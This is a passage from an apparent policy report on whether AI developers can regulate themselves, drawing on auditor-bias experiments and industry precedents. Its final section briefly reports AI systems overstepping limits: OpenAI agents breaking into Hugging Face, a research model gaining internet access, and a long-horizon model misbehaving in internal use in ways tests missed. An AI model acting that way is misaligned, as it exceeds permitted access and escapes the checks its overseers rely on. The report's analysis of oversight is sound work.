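Some agents received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some hoped for future business from the client. The type of pay did not significantly affect their private valuations. This seems to conflict with the Gujarat trial, but the experiment had only 56 agents across three kinds of pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even the flat-fee agents had a client to serve, whereas the Gujarat researchers stopped the plants from choosing their auditors. A flat fee may do little to reduce the bias of a checker who still feels that they work for the company.

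Corruption means saying something you believe is false, whereas unconscious bias changes what you believe. Suppose an AI company's safety team gets an alarming test result a week before a release. A corrupt team would hide it. A sincere team might look hard for a flaw in the test, find one, and conclude that the result was a fluke, even though it might never have looked for that flaw if the result had been reassuring. The team would feel that it had worked carefully at every step, and testing its honesty would not reveal the bias.

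Good intentions don't remove this bias, because people use the same biased view of the evidence to judge whether they are being fair. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Heavier penalties may deter deliberate lying, but people who sincerely believe they are being fair see nothing obvious to correct.

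These laboratory results are limited because the participants, unlike real auditors, did not face punishment for fraud. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also acknowledged that agents may have repeated their public valuations in private just to be consistent. That would still be a concern at an AI developer, where staff may have to assess the risks of a model they have already praised in public.

### Disclosing the conflict

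An easier remedy is to leave the conflict of interest in place and disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in an experiment published in 2005, which Cain describes in his doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students guessed the value of the coins in six jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and got advice from other students who had examined it closely.

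The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, but others earned more if it was too high. In one version of the experiment, a notice in large bold type under the advice disclosed this conflict. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
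|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure led advisers to inflate their advice by another $4. The guessers discounted the advice somewhat more, but not by enough, and their errors grew. The average guess of $18.14 was nearly correct only because guesses that were far too high cancelled out others that were far too low. Cain suggested that advisers felt freer to mislead people who had been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The advisers may also have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

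The coin jars were an imperfect test because students tended to underestimate their value, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. A follow-up with 261 people instead used the sale prices of real houses, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,000 on average when the conflict stayed hidden and $255,000 when they disclosed it.

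Later work supports only part of this. Sunita Sah's direct replication in 2019 again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. But it found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice, according to the entry for FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* in an online catalogue of replications. The moral licensing explanation is also in some doubt. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes three studies, one with 940 participants, that failed to reproduce an earlier finding that people became less generous after writing about their own good traits.

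Other experimenters have found that disclosure reduces bias when the people receiving advice get feedback or can punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, objected that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one of them, a dishonest adviser was certain to pay a penalty if the investor asked for one. Cain had a stake in this dispute, but the objection seems right for AI, because a developer that understates the risk of a rare catastrophe can almost always say it gave its honest opinion.

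Disclosure may be more useful before a conflict arises. Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* that both mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead advisers to avoid conflicts. An outside evaluator could respond to disclosure by turning down a developer's money, but the developer will always have a stake in its own model.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reform relied on a second person being able to measure the same chimney or drain and get roughly the true value. Some AI evaluations can be checked in the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks, another evaluator can run the same tasks on the same version of the model, with the same tools and safeguards. An outside body could assign the first evaluator, set the fee, and have a second team repeat a random sample of the tests.

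A judgement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is much harder to recheck. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in 1,000. If nothing happens, both could have been right. The regulator could not reward evaluators for accuracy, and usually could not prove that a report was false in order to punish it. Such judgements also leave the most room for unconscious bias. Cain and Banker argued that people find it easier to be objective when the right course is clear than when it is uncertain.

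Researchers can still detect bias without knowing the right answer. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's accounting cases had no agreed solutions, but the researchers could compare auditors randomly assigned to different employers. A similar study could give two groups of AI evaluators the same test records, tell one group that the developer had hired them and the other that a regulator had, and compare how many in each group would approve the model's release. A gap would show that the employer affected the evaluators' judgement, but not which group was closer to the truth.

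Random assignment would also be harder in AI because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Duflo and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to other sectors. They suggested longer assignments where a checker needs time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI developers, whose internal systems are complicated, but it would also give evaluators more time to adopt the company's point of view.

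The Gujarat regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the trial, it had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about 10% of the plants that filed audits. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, an AI auditor reports to a committee of the developer's board. Better incentives might make those reports more truthful, but the plants in Gujarat cut their pollution under a regulator that could shut them down over a truthful report.

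## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environment programme, had no power comparable to that of the regulator in Gujarat, which could have a polluting factory's electricity cut off. Members graded themselves, and the trade association that ran the programme expelled nobody in its first ten years or so. Outsiders could still measure how much members polluted, so researchers know more about the programme's results than about those of most self-regulation.

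### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

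*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explained that the codes set out what companies should do but not what they should achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without saying by how much, and a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

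King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, of which 130 belonged to Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, in 1990. They measured pollution using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government, weighting 246 chemicals by toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After 1990, the annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members.

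Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but that gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They therefore warned against saying that the programme made members worse, though they were more confident that it had not made them better.

They argue that a dirty company gains the most from membership that makes it look like everyone else. If outsiders cannot easily tell members apart, a company can join and enjoy the better reputation without doing the expensive work. The voluntary disclosure described earlier, in which safer companies prove their figures and expose the rest, then never starts.

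*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants and corrected for the fact that companies choose whether to join. It went further than King and Lenox, concluding that membership made pollution worse. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that membership reduced accidents. One likely reason is that an explosion stops production and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, the programme worked where companies already had their own good reasons to be careful.

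Self-regulation also seems to have protected chemical companies from one another's mistakes. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. This was good for the industry, but the public may have gained less, because a company that suffers less from a rival's accident has less reason to press that rival to operate safely.

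When the findings drew attention, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added outside verification of security (The Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, members also needed third-party certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010. On average, the new requirement had no significant effect on accidents. An outside check evidently does not help much if it has few consequences or covers the wrong things, although the study does not show which was the problem.

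### Credit ratings and financial audits

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the companies that issued the debt. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings to test the effect of the change. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, and the rise was in bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit.

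Before 2008, credit rating agencies earned a growing share of their income from rating securities backed by home loans. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies and choose the most generous. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the securities given that rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

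The agencies had also misjudged the housing market, and an agency working for investors might have made the same mistake. But John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012) examined 916 complex securities and found evidence that bad forecasting was not the only problem. One leading agency often gave its top rating to a larger part of a security than its own model supported, and the securities where this gap was largest later did worst. An AI developer whose staff can override a worrying test result has similar discretion.

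In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. Its chairman ended the scheme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them. After the 2010 oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reviewed self-policing in several industries and cited the episode as a warning.

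In the early 2000s, accounting firms regulated themselves partly by reviewing one another's work. One of these firms, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services to it. Andersen risked losing both sources of income if it challenged Enron's accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after hiding large debts in partnerships that it kept off its books. That same winter, another accounting firm, Deloitte, gave Andersen a clean review.

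Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed three things:

- Auditors may no longer sell bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and most other consulting services to the companies they audit.
- A committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints its members, and it lives on compulsory fees.

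Companies still pay their own auditors, so the Act left the conflict of interest in place but put auditors under supervision. Supervision does seem to help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of whom the board could not inspect because their governments refused to allow it. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. But in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence, though it had picked many of those audits because they looked risky.

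*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues that AI companies now report on their own safety under much the same conditions as companies reported profits before 2002. The comparison is reasonable as far as incentives go, but auditors had detailed accounting standards and could check whether a debt existed. An evaluator judging the chance of an AI catastrophe has neither advantage.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

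The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers approve technical work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than the agency's own staff could, but they work for the company that wants the approval.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a new Airbus model. It wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the new plane without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. The plane also had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

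A US House committee reported in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake. In a real flight, that delay could have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the employees in this role who replied said they had perceived possible undue pressure.

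The FAA had every power it needed, including the power to ground the 737 MAX, but relied on Boeing's employees for much of its information. Congress later required the agency to approve these employees individually and made it an offence for their managers to interfere with them. The case suggests that it would also matter a great deal who employs the evaluators embedded at an AI company.

### Company-funded drug trials

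Pharmaceutical companies cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the trials. Even so, trials that companies pay for tend to favour their products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

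| How often studies had | Risk ratio, industry-funded to other | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

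A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, 63 or 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. The evidence on harms is too limited to support any conclusion.

The industry-funded studies did better than the other studies on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment, and about equally well on the other standard checks. But a company can run a trial that passes these checks and still influence the result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or choosing a favorable measure of success. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases".

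Part of the difference could arise without bias, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless concluded that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results. An auditor who only checks whether an AI developer ran its tests correctly could therefore miss most of the problem. The auditor would also need a say in which tests to run.

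### Nuclear power, the best case for self-regulation

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% after the accident, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. One company's accident had hurt every operator, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited INPO with much of the later improvement in nuclear safety.

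The Deepwater Horizon commission described how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked around 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. One third were permanent inspectors, one third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were engineers borrowed for a single inspection, who could not come from the company being inspected. The team prepared for two weeks and spent two weeks at the plant, where it also judged how the operators handled simulated emergencies.

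INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. The head of a company whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant down, and INPO had last given one in the late 1980s.

Plants with low grades also paid more for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company through which the plants insured themselves against damage on their own sites, considered the grades when setting its prices. It also required owners to belong to INPO or show they had equivalent oversight, and nobody had ever left INPO. Federal law gave operators another reason to watch each other, since the Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of a major accident at any one plant. Jack Devanney, a blogger who called this arrangement a "suicide pact",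 thinks INPO is far more effective than the government's inspectors.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. From 1984 INPO repeatedly reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where staff had been sleeping on the job. The owner did too little about them, and the NRC, which alone had the power to close the plant, ordered it to shut. An INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

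By 2010, American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s and exposed their workers to much less radiation. The Deepwater Horizon commission gave the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) part of the credit. It also noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, had accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether an industry-funded body could be impartial.

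The public has little way to settle that dispute, because INPO does not publish its grades or assessments, although it tells the NRC about serious problems. INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, admitted at a 2026 conference that 13 years earlier "we weren't very transparent with our regulator", according to the transcript in NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). He said that INPO had since become more transparent and now monitors plants continuously. At the same event, a senior NRC official said that INPO had sometimes spotted a plant's decline before the agency did.

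The industry's good record has since become a reason for the government to check it less. In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved changes that will cut its routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, although each plant will keep at least two resident inspectors. By 2028 plant owners will also run the mock attacks that test their security while the NRC observes (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). Nuclear Engineering International reported that 90 of 95 reactors were in the agency's best category for 2025. But an NRC employee told CNN that the agency's inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems.

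If the record holds up over many years of lighter inspection, self-regulation will look stronger than it does now. But Willard himself said that INPO believes in "a strong, independent regulator".

### Gavoor's case for effective self-regulation

The legal scholar Aram Gavoor accepts that voluntary promises are not enough. *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) defends industry bodies that write enforceable rules, audit their members and punish violations. A company that broke the rules could lose its membership or certification, and with it access to some customers. The paper argues that credible self-regulation can be in a developer's economic interest, and City Journal quoted Gavoor as saying that companies regulate themselves partly to keep the government away.

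Much of the argument rests on how weak the alternatives have become. Congress is slow and divided, AI policy changes with each president, and states are passing conflicting laws. Recent Supreme Court decisions have also made it easier for companies to challenge federal agencies, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of the law. Gavoor therefore expects industry bodies to do much of the governing of AI in the near term, whether or not critics approve.

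This is persuasive as a forecast, but INPO's history makes the remedy look less promising. A powerful agency backed INPO, whereas Gavoor recommends self-regulation because agencies are losing power. Gavoor partly answers this by suggesting that the government could support an industry body in other ways, such as buying AI only from companies that meet the body's benchmarks. That could work on developers that depend heavily on government contracts, but it would do less to restrain one that earned nearly all its money elsewhere.

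Stockbroking, where the SEC oversees an industry body that can expel its members, offers a more mixed precedent. The Cato Institute (2026) pointed out that gaps in self-regulation led Congress to expand the SEC's powers in 1975, four decades after it first wrote the system into law.

Gavoor treats antitrust law as the main obstacle. Competitors usually may not agree to boycott one another, so a careless member could sue an industry body that shuts it out. King and Lenox thought this was one reason the chemical association used such gentle methods. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that courts have sometimes been more lenient towards the standards of professional groups such as engineers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, examines legal exemptions that would let AI developers cooperate on safety. INPO largely avoided the problem because its members'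 main penalties came from an insurer and a federal agency.

### What separated success from failure

| Case | Could outsiders measure the outcome? | Could anyone punish members? | Did a regulator stand behind it? | Did one firm's failure hurt all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Yes, for emissions | Expulsion was possible but unused | Not for the codes | Yes, through reputation |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Only when borrowers defaulted | Rarely | Weakly | Partly |
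| 737 MAX certification | Too late, after the crashes | Yes | Yes, but it depended on Boeing for information | Mostly Boeing |
| Company-funded drug trials | Partly, through independent trials | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes | Mostly no |
| Financial audits before 2002 | Usually only after a collapse | Rarely | Yes, but it left routine checks to the profession | Partly |
| Nuclear peer inspection | Yes, for shutdowns and radiation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

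Only the nuclear scheme has a clear yes in every column. Shared reputation was not enough in the chemical industry, and Boeing's regulator missed information it needed despite its strong formal powers. Andrew King drew a similar lesson in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. It listed outside pressure on members, impartial checks and a way to revise the rules as features of the more effective programmes.

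But one success and five troubled cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most. Nuclear power also differed in ways that the table leaves out, and any of these could explain its success too. King and Lenox noted that INPO had few members and that regulation had reduced competition between them, which must have made it easier to lend engineers to a struggling company.

INPO's success is also harder to demonstrate than Responsible Care's failure. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care members with non-members, but every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO. Plants might have become safer without it, because the NRC could also learn from Three Mile Island. The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence too. If each of 104 reactors had a 1 in 3,000 chance of melting down every year, there would still be about a 35% chance of no meltdowns in 30 years. The falls in shutdowns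 and radiation are better evidence because both were common enough to measure.

Researchers also choose their cases after they know how things turned out. In 2011, the Deepwater Horizon commission praised the FAA's use of Boeing employees to act on its behalf as "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts". The commission had reason to, since major airline accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five in 1991, despite a huge increase in flights. A table of cases drawn up in 2011 would have listed Boeing among the successes. The industries that regulate themselves are atypical too. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations adopt environmental codes where the public already thinks an industry is unsafe or untrustworthy.

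As with nuclear power, AI is easier to oversee because there are only a few frontier developers to watch. In other respects it is closer to offshore oil, where the commission doubted that INPO's methods could simply be copied. American nuclear plants used a few familiar designs, while oil companies worked in changing conditions with equipment they wanted to keep secret. AI developers have even more to hide from one another. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Google's newest model would learn valuable trade secrets.

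AI developers also lack INPO's means of enforcement. No federal agency can revoke an unsafe developer's licence, and no insurer requires developers to join a safety body to get cover. The industry also has no steady count of small failures, like emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants, that would show whether a developer was becoming more careless before a disaster.

It is also uncertain whether AI companies are hostages of each other. Akhil Bhardwaj, who wrote the Live Science article, thinks they are, since one serious accident could discredit the whole industry. A frightening enough accident probably would, but after a smaller one, customers might just move to a competitor, as some airlines could turn to Airbus. The law already required nuclear operators to help pay for a rival's accident, so they did not have to guess how much it would cost them.

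## How AI companies have kept and changed their own rules

Researchers have no steady count of near-misses at AI developers, so they have mostly measured whether the companies can show that they do what they promised, which is easier to measure.

### Scoring the promises

By July 2024, 16 companies had signed the voluntary commitments that the White House first announced in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for a question only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

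The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%.

Companies scored much lower on some commitments than on others. They averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but half the companies made no models that generate either and got those points automatically.

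A company could score low and still have kept its commitments, because only one of the eight required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons to keep security arrangements private. A company with excellent security would score zero for protecting its model weights if it described none of its measures. High scores can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, while noting that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

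The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to judge the companies instead of counting documents. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. They used evidence gathered up to June 3, including company documents, news reports, test results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged the grades.

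Anthropic scored highest, earning a C+ with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its preparations against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its control over its future.

The institute acknowledged that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it had to assume official company reports were true. A company can also lose marks over a disagreement about policy, since one of the 37 indicators records whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Another records whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire. The reviewers included the founder of a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The grades still have some value, but they are expert opinions about mostly public evidence, which other experts might weigh differently.

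*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured only disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and sell their main model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers collected information on the other six. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025.

That fall was probably less severe than it looks, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. Details that are easier to compare give better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), all nine companies that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 editions wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic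 and Mistral did not in 2025.

Many of the questions cover matters that have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as water use, the pay of data workers and the cost of training. A company could keep all of this secret and still have a safe model. IBM scored 95, far ahead of any company that competes to build the most capable models, while Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last place with xAI at 14.

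| Company | White House commitments shown to be met | Safety Index score, July 2026 | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | −5 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | −14 |
| Google | 77% | 2.01 | −6 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | −29 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 0.65 | First scored in 2025 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | 0.33 | −37 |

The first two columns rank the companies in nearly the same order. Careful companies may publish more, but both sets of scores relied heavily on what companies published, so they would favour a company that published more even if it were no safer. The White House study and the transparency index also used similar methods and shared two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani.

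### Safety documents that came late

A safety report is less useful if it appears after the public has started using the model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, and about three weeks later published the model card, a short report on performance and safety. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that OpenAI had already been accused of not delivering its safety reports on time.

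A company may have run the tests even if it did not publish a report. Google and OpenAI also gave explanations, but each relied on a term the company had defined itself. A company that decides what counts as a full release or a frontier model can follow its own rule without publishing test results for a model that millions of people use.

Companies also use new models internally before they release them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A system card published on release day would be too late to prevent an accident inside the company, even if it reached customers on time.

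### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. The company said its system of safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It revised the policy four times over the next two and a half years. The table lists the main changes, mostly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

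| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for models that speed up AI research; new reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full reassessment after six months of improvements to a model instead of three; an ability to replicate itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
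| 2.2, May 2025 | | Protection against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; a public list of safety goals; outside review in some cases | The promise to pause; the promise to adopt much stronger security whatever rivals do |

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause before removing it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI, describes how an escape clause changed across earlier versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund faulted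 Anthropic for not correcting them.

In February 2026 Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

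Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If it has such a model, or soon will, and clearly leads everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and it cannot yet match them. But it does not promise to delay if a close competitor is careless, which is when the race model described earlier predicts that companies will cut safety.

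The critics' main complaint was about trust. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now thought AI companies' safety promises were worthless. Williams and Freund were also concerned at first, mainly because dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They became more positive after studying the policy, partly because Anthropic kept all its existing protections.

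They also pointed out that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a company to stop work, as under the old rule, the company has a strong incentive to find that the model has not crossed it. Removing the penalty might therefore lead Anthropic to report risks more honestly. But the change also has a serious drawback, since Anthropic could now report an unacceptable risk and release the model anyway.

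Anthropic put out three more versions between April and the end of May 2026.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version has two main danger levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but the framework lets the company's leadership reject that advice.

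The 2025 version also said that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said that it would not do this lightly and would still keep its safeguards at "a level more protective" than the other developer's. The clause relies on OpenAI to judge a rival's safeguards, which it probably knows little more about than outsiders do.

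The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer said that under the resulting rule, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". If every company has such a rule, one careless developer can release all the others from their promises.

In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework. Most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By August 2026 OpenAI was dealing with some of them in practice.

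### Pauses and restricted releases

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a model that could work on a single task for a long time had behaved badly when some staff used it, in ways the company's tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also came to light that month. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

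OpenAI announced its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also extended automated monitoring to more of its training, which it estimated took extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored training used. OpenAI said the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

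A broader pause came the following month. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company said that it now ran frontier training without live internet access. It had also begun to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

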